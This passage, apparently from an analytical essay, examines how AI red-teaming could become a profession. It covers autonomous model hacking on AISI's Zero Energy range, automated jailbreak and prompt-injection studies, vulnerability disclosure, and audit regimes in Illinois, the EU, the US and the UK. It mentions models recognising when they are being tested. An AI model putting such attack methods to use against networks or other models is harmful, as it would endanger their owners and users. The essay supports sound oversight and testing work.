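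The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range the first time the institute used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. According to the institute, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier range with a planted route in the spring, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

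Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the conditions of the test, several of which helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so although they had no passwords, they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

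These conditions make the result a poor guide to whether a criminal could rob a well-defended company. They matter less for the future of penetration testers, who often start from an agreed foothold and may not need to hide from the client's staff. The $168 spent on running the model is less than a consultant would usually charge for a day, but it doesn't cover the people who still have to agree the scope, supervise the attack and explain the findings to the client.

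Models still fail at some of the hardest work. The testing company Irregular tests them with challenges on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the Hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges.

### More flaws than people can handle

The CVE list was growing by about 20,000 entries a year in 2020, when Spring and colleagues considered giving gradient descent a CVE identifier. It grew by 48,150 in 2025 and by almost 98,000 in the first ten and a half months of 2026, according to one count in Cornelißen (2026), *100.000 CVEs*. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 CVEs of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June,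 roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Deciding which flaws to fix first has therefore become harder, even as finding them has become easier. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that besides severity scores, security teams need to know which flaws attackers are exploiting, which systems are exposed and what a break-in would cost the business.

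Open-source maintainers feel the strain most directly. In April, Jeremy Stanley described a "seemingly unending deluge" of AI-assisted reports on a security mailing list. He was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that a language model had found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret while he worked on a fix. Walton (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied by listing ways AI could help, such as sorting reports and drafting patches, but warned that a project would need very thorough tests of its own software because people would be checking less of the work.

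The organisations that set the customs of disclosure have since come to share Stanley's doubt about secrecy. Many finders give a vendor 90 days before they publish, assuming that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, used to allow 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it. In November it dropped the extra 30 days. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. The 90-day limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Vendors had warned that an immediate cut would expose users to unfixed flaws.

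Three days later Anthropic announced a faster change. From January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that different people are increasingly finding the same bugs.

The two policies treat human judgement differently. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to argue with vendors about each one. It used to decide whether a bug counted as fixed before applying its deadline, but it now applies the deadline regardless, so that both sides can automate the process. Anthropic, however, exempts its AI tools' findings from its deadline if no person has reviewed them. Reviewing findings is still a job at Anthropic, but Project Zero's change suggests that judgement may not stay with people just because machines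 do it badly, since an organisation with too many findings may stop making some of the judgements.

### How one model tests another

Developers can automate AI red-teaming with a loop. Suppose an airline wants to know whether its chatbot will promise refunds that the airline does not offer. One model writes 100 messages from imaginary customers, the chatbot answers them, and a grader scores each answer by how close it comes to promising such a refund. A program then shows the first model the messages that drew the highest-scoring answers and asks for 100 more like them. After 50 rounds, the airline has 5,000 graded answers without anyone writing a message by hand.

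The loop finds only the failures its grader measures. If the chatbot invents a departure time or is cruel to a bereaved customer, the answer scores zero and the program moves on. A person reading the same conversation would probably stop and report the problem.

Automated red-teaming loops tend to repeat themselves, because the easiest way to score well is to reuse whatever worked last time. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues trained one model to provoke offensive replies from another, and it became good at this largely by asking over and over what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Later systems also reward the attacking model for trying something new, but someone has to define "new", since two messages may share no words and still exploit the same weakness.

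### People and programs compared

The best-known comparison of people with programs favours automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website that sets puzzles in attacking AI models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, though only about 5% of users automated anything. Automation did best on puzzles that called for systematic search. On some puzzles that needed a creative idea, people who solved them by hand were about five times as fast as automated approaches.

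Users chose for themselves whether to automate, and those who could write a program to attack a model probably knew more about models than the average visitor, which may explain part of the gap. The puzzles also suit automation, since each has a definite solution and the website can check at once whether a user has found it. Few developers could check so easily whether a chatbot had given harmful medical advice. A person wrote or set up each of the automated attacks, so the study is better evidence that testers should learn to program than that companies can do without testers.

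*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Automated attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers also held a prize contest with more than 500 entrants, who beat every defence they faced. A crowd could therefore still match good automated methods, though few companies can assemble one before each release. The automated attacks relied on experts too, because the researchers had to work out how to adapt them.

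Security offers similar evidence about combining human and automated testing. The AI Security Institute used AI models to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems, and the methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive and useful results. In one of these methods, staff built a purpose-made automated test, and in another, a person worked alongside the model.

Cost is harder to compare. A program can send a thousand prompts for less than a person charges for an hour, but the total should include the time people spend setting it up and reading what it flags. Novelty is even harder to compare, because a team would need to know which failures people found that the program never would have. Crucible's puzzles can't be used to identify these, since everyone was looking for the same solutions. Both studies date from 2025, and models have since improved so much at hacking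 that the programs would probably do better today, perhaps on the creative puzzles as well.

### What is left for a person to decide

The airline's loop could start only after someone decided that a false promise of a refund was a failure. A model could have suggested this and probably many other things to test. But the airline would still have to choose how many wrong answers it could tolerate and how many honest customers it was willing to turn away. Those choices affect people who never agreed to the test, which is a good reason for a named person to make them.

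Someone also has to check the grader, but a tester could estimate how often it is wrong by reading perhaps 200 of the 5,000 answers, including many that it passed.

Judging uplift may take longer to automate, at least for biological weapons. A program that attacks a computer can detect within seconds whether the attack worked, but a grader for biology can only compare a model's answer with what specialists already believe.

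Finally, someone has to be accountable for the conclusion. A client who relies on a report wants to be able to ask why the tester thought the model was safe enough, and to hold someone responsible for the answer. A model can write a convincing explanation, but it has no reputation or livelihood to lose if it is wrong. This gives people a role even where models are the better testers, though that role could become a formality if the person who signs the report has only skimmed thousands of pages of machine-written findings.

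### Where beginners would learn

A more pessimistic view is that automation will take over the simple work that teaches people to do harder work. Many hackers taught themselves on simple flaws, and bug bounties paid them while they improved. Now XBOW's tool can reach the top of HackerOne's US ranking, and a beginner who finds an easy flaw may learn that several automated tools have already reported it. In AI red-teaming, beginners usually start by writing prompts by hand, which is the easiest part to automate.

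This can happen without anyone intending it, as it did in surgery. Beane (2019), in *Shadow Learning*, studied trainees in hospitals that had adopted surgical robots. Senior surgeons had needed a trainee's help in open surgery, but with a robot they could do almost everything themselves. Most trainees therefore spent their time watching rather than practicing, and few became skilled, even though the hospitals still needed surgeons.

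Britain's CHECK scheme could have the same trouble, because it depends on team members rising to become team leaders. If consultancies replace most team members with software, they will save money for some years and then run short of leaders. A single firm has little reason to prevent this, since a junior it trains may leave for a competitor.

On a more hopeful reading, testers will spend their time designing tests and vouching for the results. For Zero Energy, for example, people spent five months deciding what a realistic network should contain and securing it, and a model then broke into it in hours. AISI's staff also had to notice the setup mistake and explain how it affected the result. They now plan a new version that separates breaking in from moving around once inside. If tests stop being useful this quickly, people who can build them could have steady work.

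Losing some entry-level work to automation would not matter much. One tester whom Ren and colleagues interviewed had to write prompts from a list of several thousand sensitive terms, and the last thousand probably taught him little. Beginners could learn more by checking a grader's verdicts against their own and asking a senior colleague about the disagreements. But employers would have to pay for that training, whereas clients used to pay for beginners' routine testing because they needed it done.

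Designing tests also takes fewer people than running them by hand, so fewer testers will be needed unless demand grows a great deal. It may grow, since developers release models every few months and companies keep giving those models new tools and data. Zero Energy and the CVE counts measure what machines can find, not hiring. Better evidence would be the number of juniors that security firms and AI developers hire over the next few years, and how many of them can later spot a mistake that the software missed.

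## Which occupation the differences predict

AI red-teaming could plausibly become one of four occupations. It could become a specialism within security, which is one way to read Pete Bryan's forecast that people will drop the "AI" from its name. It could become an assurance profession like financial audit, whose members check a company's claims and sign an opinion that other people rely on. It could remain a job for developers' own engineers, who call on outside experts when needed. Or governments could employ the testers and send them into the companies.

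Each property of model failures makes some of these outcomes more likely and others less so:

| Forecast | Property that helps it most | Property that hurts it most | Precedent | What people would see if it were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specialism within security | Developers often cannot remove a failure | Judging a failure may take a biologist or chemist | Testers of industrial control systems | Security firms sell one test of a model and the network around it |
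| An assurance profession | Only the developer can correct a failure | A failure happens only some of the time | Financial audit | Regulators or customers refuse a model without a signed report |
| Engineers on the developer's staff | Only the developer can correct a failure | Developers often cannot remove a failure | Carmakers' crash testers | Most jobs are with developers, and each trains its own people |
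| Government evaluators | Judging a failure may take a biologist or chemist | Developers often cannot remove a failure | Inspectors at nuclear power stations | Testers have security clearances and a legal right of entry |

More than one of these could come true. A large bank, for example, employs internal auditors, hires an outside firm to audit its accounts and receives visits from government examiners. The three groups do overlapping work, but they have separate careers and answer to different people.

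### A branch of security

Security testers are the natural choice for testing products whose model can take actions, such as an assistant that reads email and issues refunds. The deployer's best defence against prompt injection is to limit what the model can access, and security professionals are used to limiting access. Attacks that fail some of the time also matter more for these products than for others, because one success can do harm. If a tester gets the assistant to forward a single private email, the client has enough reason to stop it from sending mail without permission.

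Testers of industrial control systems have remained part of the security profession despite their specialist knowledge, and testers of email assistants could do the same. But a security firm would rarely need someone to judge whether a chatbot's advice on growing a pathogen would work.

If this forecast is right, the UK Cyber Security Council will probably add AI to its list of specialisms, and reports of model failures will go through CERT/CC.

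### An opinion for others to rely on

In a financial audit, a company's managers prepare its accounts and an outside firm checks them. The auditors examine a sample of transactions and the controls that should catch errors. They sign an opinion on whether the accounts are free of serious misstatements. They do not promise that every figure is right, and they leave the company to correct any mistakes.

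An AI auditor could work in much the same way. If a developer announced that testers had spent 1,700 hours on its biology safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, the auditor would ask who the testers were, what they counted as universal, and whether anyone outside the programme had found one. The auditor would not need to retrain the model, just as a financial auditor does not need to keep the client's books.

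Last year's invoices stay the same each time an auditor checks them, but a model may answer differently tomorrow or when a prompt looks like a test. An opinion on how a model will behave is therefore much harder to support than an opinion on last year's accounts. An AI auditor could more easily support a report on what the developer did and what its tests found.

Members of a real AI auditing profession would share not only a job title but also a standard for how much testing an audit opinion requires, and a careless member could lose the right to sign such opinions.

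### Engineers on the staff

Only the developer can correct a closed model, so it makes sense for the person who finds a failure to work near the people who can retrain it. An employee can test versions that nobody outside has seen, run hundreds of thousands of attempts and search records of real use. Safeguards need constant attention, so she will also have plenty of work between releases. The developer can bring in a virologist for the few findings that need one.

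Carmakers similarly employ engineers to crash prototypes long before a regulator or consumer group crashes the finished car, and those engineers have good careers without a public licence to do it.

The weakness of this arrangement also comes from failures that nobody can remove, because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a company about to launch a product is not a neutral judge. The testers in China whose managers told them to stop, or hinted that they should let the defenders win, ran into this problem. In-house testing may therefore fail to satisfy anyone outside the company, even if it employs the most people.

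### Inspectors from the government

Government evaluators could work inside AI companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power stations and slaughterhouses. Governments already employ weapons specialists, and people with security clearances can discuss a model's dangerous answer that a private tester could not show to a colleague.

The small number of developers also makes government-run assessment practical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that there are roughly five frontier labs, and that the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. It also warns that a rule requiring assessment before release would only be as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Developers release models every few months and adjust their safeguards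 in between, whereas a nuclear plant changes slowly. An agency that fell behind would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely tested.

Evaluators would then have civil service careers. Their security clearances and employers' names would show that they were qualified, as a certificate does elsewhere.

### Diagnosing without treating

Jurisdiction in Abbott's sense includes treating a problem as well as diagnosing it. On a strict reading, an outside red-teamer could not have jurisdiction over a closed model's failures, because they cannot fix the model. But auditors cannot correct a company's accounts either, and auditing is among the most firmly established professions.

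Auditors avoid the difficulty because their opinion addresses a different problem, which is whether investors can believe a company's managers. Investors cannot inspect the company's books, and the managers, who can, have a reason to make the company look better than it is. The opinion is also hard to ignore, because by law a company with publicly traded shares generally cannot file its annual accounts without an auditor's report. Managers who learn that their auditor will not sign usually change the accounts, so an auditor can get errors corrected even though she cannot correct them herself.

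Outside red-teamers would need someone in the investor's position, such as a regulator who has to approve a model or a hospital that will not buy one without a report. That regulator or buyer would also need the power to refuse the model, because a red-teamer is only an adviser if the developer can release the model whatever the report contains.

The history of audit suggests that the legal duty can come before the profession. Britain first required companies to appoint auditors in 1844, when an auditor did not have to be an accountant. Parliament dropped the requirement in 1856, restored it in 1900 and did not generally require auditors to hold a professional qualification until 1948. In the meantime, accountants had organised their own professional bodies.

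### What Illinois asks of an auditor

Illinois created a duty of this kind for AI in July 2026, when it became the first American state to require independent annual audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The audits start in 2028.

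The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the part of the Act on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people. If the developer promises in its framework to have outside tests done before each release, the auditor checks whether they took place. So most of the job is examining the company. But the same part of the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor might have to repeat some of the developer's tests to check those statements.

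The Act does not reserve this work for any profession. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm with a few red-teamers on contract could meet that requirement more easily than a highly skilled red-teamer who works alone. Financial auditors already rely on property valuers in this way, but sign the audit opinion themselves. AI red-teamers could likewise have plenty of work in a field that accountants control.

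To be independent, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and neither the auditor's payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do in financial audit. The audit provisions do not define a financial interest. Share ownership is easy to check, but an auditor that owns no shares in a client may still be lenient if the client pays it millions for other advice. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor was earning more from the company for other services than for the audit. Congress responded by restricting such services and setting up a body to inspect auditors.

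Auditors in Illinois will get better access than most outside red-teamers have now. The developer must let them see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it can require them to read documents on its premises and forbid them to make copies. The auditor's report must explain the audit's methods and assess the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which also goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

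The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have spent decades writing such standards for financial audits, but AI red-teaming had no agreed best practices when CSET's workshop met in December 2024. The first auditors may therefore have to borrow general rules on evidence and independence and work out the technical part themselves.

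One definition favours one side of the argument about uplift by excluding from catastrophic risk any information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore excuse an answer by pointing to a textbook, but not by pointing to a rival's chatbot. This addresses the worry that each new model could be excused because it adds only a little to the last. Someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether the textbook contains similar information.

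The auditor's power will depend on what follows a bad report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those are small sums for companies of this size. Publication may worry them more, especially if customers or insurers read the reports.

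### Europe's qualified evaluators

European rules focus more on testing the model itself. Developers of the most capable models can show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act by signing and following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. In the July 2025 text, signatories promise to have a model tested by independent external evaluators as well as their own staff.

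An evaluator is "adequately qualified" if it has significant expertise in the risk concerned, skill and experience in testing models, and proper information security, and agrees to protect any commercial secrets it needs to access. For biological weapons, requiring both subject expertise and testing experience rules out a security firm that knows nothing about biology and a biology department that has never tested a model. An organisation can meet both requirements by putting biologists and model testers on one team, as SecureBio does.

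The Code also describes who should be on evaluation teams. Its examples of suitable qualifications are a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk; having designed a published and respected test for it; or three years' work in a directly relevant field. The list includes no professional certificates. Self-taught testers could qualify through equivalent experience, but the list mostly describes researchers.

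A developer can skip external evaluators if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one adequately qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

The second exemption allows for the possibility that there may not be enough evaluators. It also gives developers who would rather avoid an outside test a reason to reject applicants, because the developer first decides whether they are good enough. The Commission's AI Office could challenge a doubtful search. How often developers use the exemption would be a useful measure of whether this occupation exists yet, though frequent use would suggest either that testers are scarce or that developers don't want to be tested.

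The Code sets good conditions for evaluators who are admitted. They should have adequate access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the developer may not store or analyse what they type without their permission. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. That is enough time for many jailbreak attempts, but not for a study like the eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices.

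### Washington's competing plans

American politicians have proposed at least three kinds of evaluator, and the most immediate plan is voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety by then. Minimum internal standards for technical controls are due a month later, so the auditors may be hired before there are standards to audit against. No date has been set for the auditors to finish.

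*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would go further. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would instead rely on independent verification organisations. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

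MONITOR would come closest to giving private evaluators the kind of power auditors have, because a developer would need approval to release its product, and that approval would presumably depend on the evaluators' work. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a weaker arrangement in the version of FRONTIER that Trahan developed with Representative Jay Obernolte. Verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year. If they found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

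SAFE would settle the question of independence most directly, since the evaluators would not depend on the developer for their pay. One of the bill's sponsors, Celeste Maloy, described it as bringing in "an outside set of eyes", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But the evaluators would work inside the company every day and could come to see things its way. Hashim and colleagues object mainly that most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months.

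Anthropic's proposal, a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress, would require the least of evaluators. The draft was obtained by Politico, whose story is summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as in Illinois, if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it.

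Evaluators could register without passing a test of competence. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that they could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. He quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Evaluators would have a legal role, but nobody would have to accept their opinion. If the government wanted to block a model, a court would decide every question without deferring to them.

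Licensing could also do harm if it kept out the few people who can do the work. The Washington Examiner piece names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as sources of the strongest independent testing, and describes them as small organisations that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A regulator could give such organisations provisional licences, which would be better than letting anyone register. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the part of its draft that would override state laws, and has suggested that future proposals will address some of the other complaints.

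### Who would do most of the work

Nearly all these arrangements rely on the developer's own staff to do most of the testing. The European Code adds external evaluators to internal ones, the White House agreement calls for an internal team as well as an auditor, and Illinois asks its auditors to check what the company has done. Only SAFE would have the government test every new frontier model. The forecast that staff engineers will do the red-teaming therefore looks the safest for developers of the most capable models, whatever happens to the bills.

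Outside evaluators could have a lot of influence, but there may not be many of them. If each of the six companies in the White House agreement kept 50 outside evaluators busy all year, that would make 300 jobs. Three hundred people could hardly support their own university courses, examiners and disciplinary body, so they would be more likely to join an existing profession or work for a government.

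Deployers offer a much larger market, and security firms are well suited to finding most of the problems that deployers can fix themselves. A bank that already pays for an annual penetration test will probably ask the same firm to test its chatbot, and hire someone else only if it has an unusual worry, such as whether the chatbot treats customers fairly.

A broader profession of AI assurance could still develop, with red-teaming as one source of evidence. Its members would also check how a company keeps records, handles complaints and makes decisions. The British government is trying to build roughly this kind of profession.

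### Britain starts with people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that AI assurance employs 12,500 people in Britain and was worth £1.01 billion in 2024. AI assurance covers far more than red-teaming, including checks on bias, risk management and legal compliance. The government considered three ways to help buyers find good providers: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms they work for.

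It chose to start by certifying individuals. Certifying processes can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying security products, approval took six months to a year on average. Assurance firms also combine processes differently for each client, and certifying one process might give a false impression of consensus. Accrediting firms depends on technical standards, which are still few and narrow. Employing people with a recognised qualification could help a firm prove its quality, and the qualification would give newcomers a route into the work.

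Britain is deliberately copying what it did for security, using the UK Cyber Security Council as its template, although uptake of the Council's titles has been modest. In its roadmap, the government concedes that setting up a regulated body and a professional standard at once "may be premature". It gave a consortium three tasks for its first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and an account of the information that assurance providers need from clients. Certification would come later, probably starting with AI auditing.

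The consortium started work in 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reported its launch in June, chaired by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. techUK, a trade association, leads the group that represents industry. The consortium's three tasks had not changed, and no certificate was available yet. techUK wrote that there is demand for assurance but no profession to deliver it credibly.

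Demand may be coming from the private sector as well as from governments. According to techUK, investors are asking for assurance evidence before they put money into a company, and insurers are considering it when they decide on cover. techUK has some incentive to be optimistic, because its members would gain from a larger market. But if insurers started refusing to cover untested products, people would rely on AI auditors' opinions without any new law.

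Deciding what an auditor should know will be harder than agreeing a code of ethics. Research with the Alan Turing Institute for the roadmap found that every audit role needs specialist knowledge of the sector, and that auditors must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. One certificate could not show that somebody is ready to audit both a hospital's diagnostic tool and a bank's lending model. The Cyber Security Council divides its titles into specialisms for a similar reason. Firms mostly train their own auditors because the available courses are expensive or of little practical use.

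### Whether to certify now or wait

Critics of early certification worry that it would entrench immature methods. An examiner has to decide which answers are right, and experts on testing AI models still disagree about that. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. A tester who qualified in 2023 might have learned to write clever chatbot prompts by hand, but would now need to direct automated attacks, test agents and account for the possibility that a model recognizes it is being tested.

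A bad standard can be hard to get rid of. Firms that have paid to train their staff in it will want to keep it, and so will the people who teach it. Clients and regulators may accept the standard test and stop asking what it leaves out. A tester who thinks it misses something important would have to look for that in her own time, because no client would pay for the extra work.

Some supporters of private verifiers use a similar argument against detailed rules. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, wrote in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" would not work. He wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. That accountability could work for common failures. If a verifier approves a chatbot that invents refunds every week, customers will complain and the verifier will lose business. But disasters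 are rare, so a verifier who does no useful work on biological weapons could have a perfect record for years.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Suppose two firms offer to test a hospital's chatbot, one for £5,000 and the other for £50,000, and both report no serious failures. The hospital cannot tell whether the expensive firm tested more thoroughly, so next year it hires the cheap one, and the careful firm has to test less thoroughly or find other work. Bullock's prediction about the Anthropic draft describes the same process at the top of the market.

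Buyers already seem to have this trouble. The roadmap describes the quality of British assurance services as "currently unclear" and the existing certificates as hard to judge. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning what an evaluator does. If audits become compulsory before buyers can judge their quality, companies will have to buy them anyway.

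Both sides have a point, because some of what a tester needs to know changes much faster than the rest. The statistics of repeated trials will be the same in ten years, and testers will still need to measure a grader's mistakes, keep honest records, declare conflicts of interest and know when to ask a biologist. An exam could cover these things now with little risk of becoming obsolete. The British consortium's decision to begin with ethics and a map of skills fits this approach.

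A permanent certificate is a poor way to certify skill in finding AI failures. Even CHECK's three-year limit on technical certificates would be long for AI, since developers may replace their models several times before a certificate expires. A regulator could instead train a model with hidden failures and see which testers find them. Outside bodies test medical laboratories in a similar way, by sending them samples whose contents are already known to the sender. Buyers would learn which testers were good at finding failures, and testers could use any method. Somebody would have to build a new model for each round, because testers could learn the answers from earlier rounds. A tester who found every planted failure could also still miss a kind that nobody had thought to plant.
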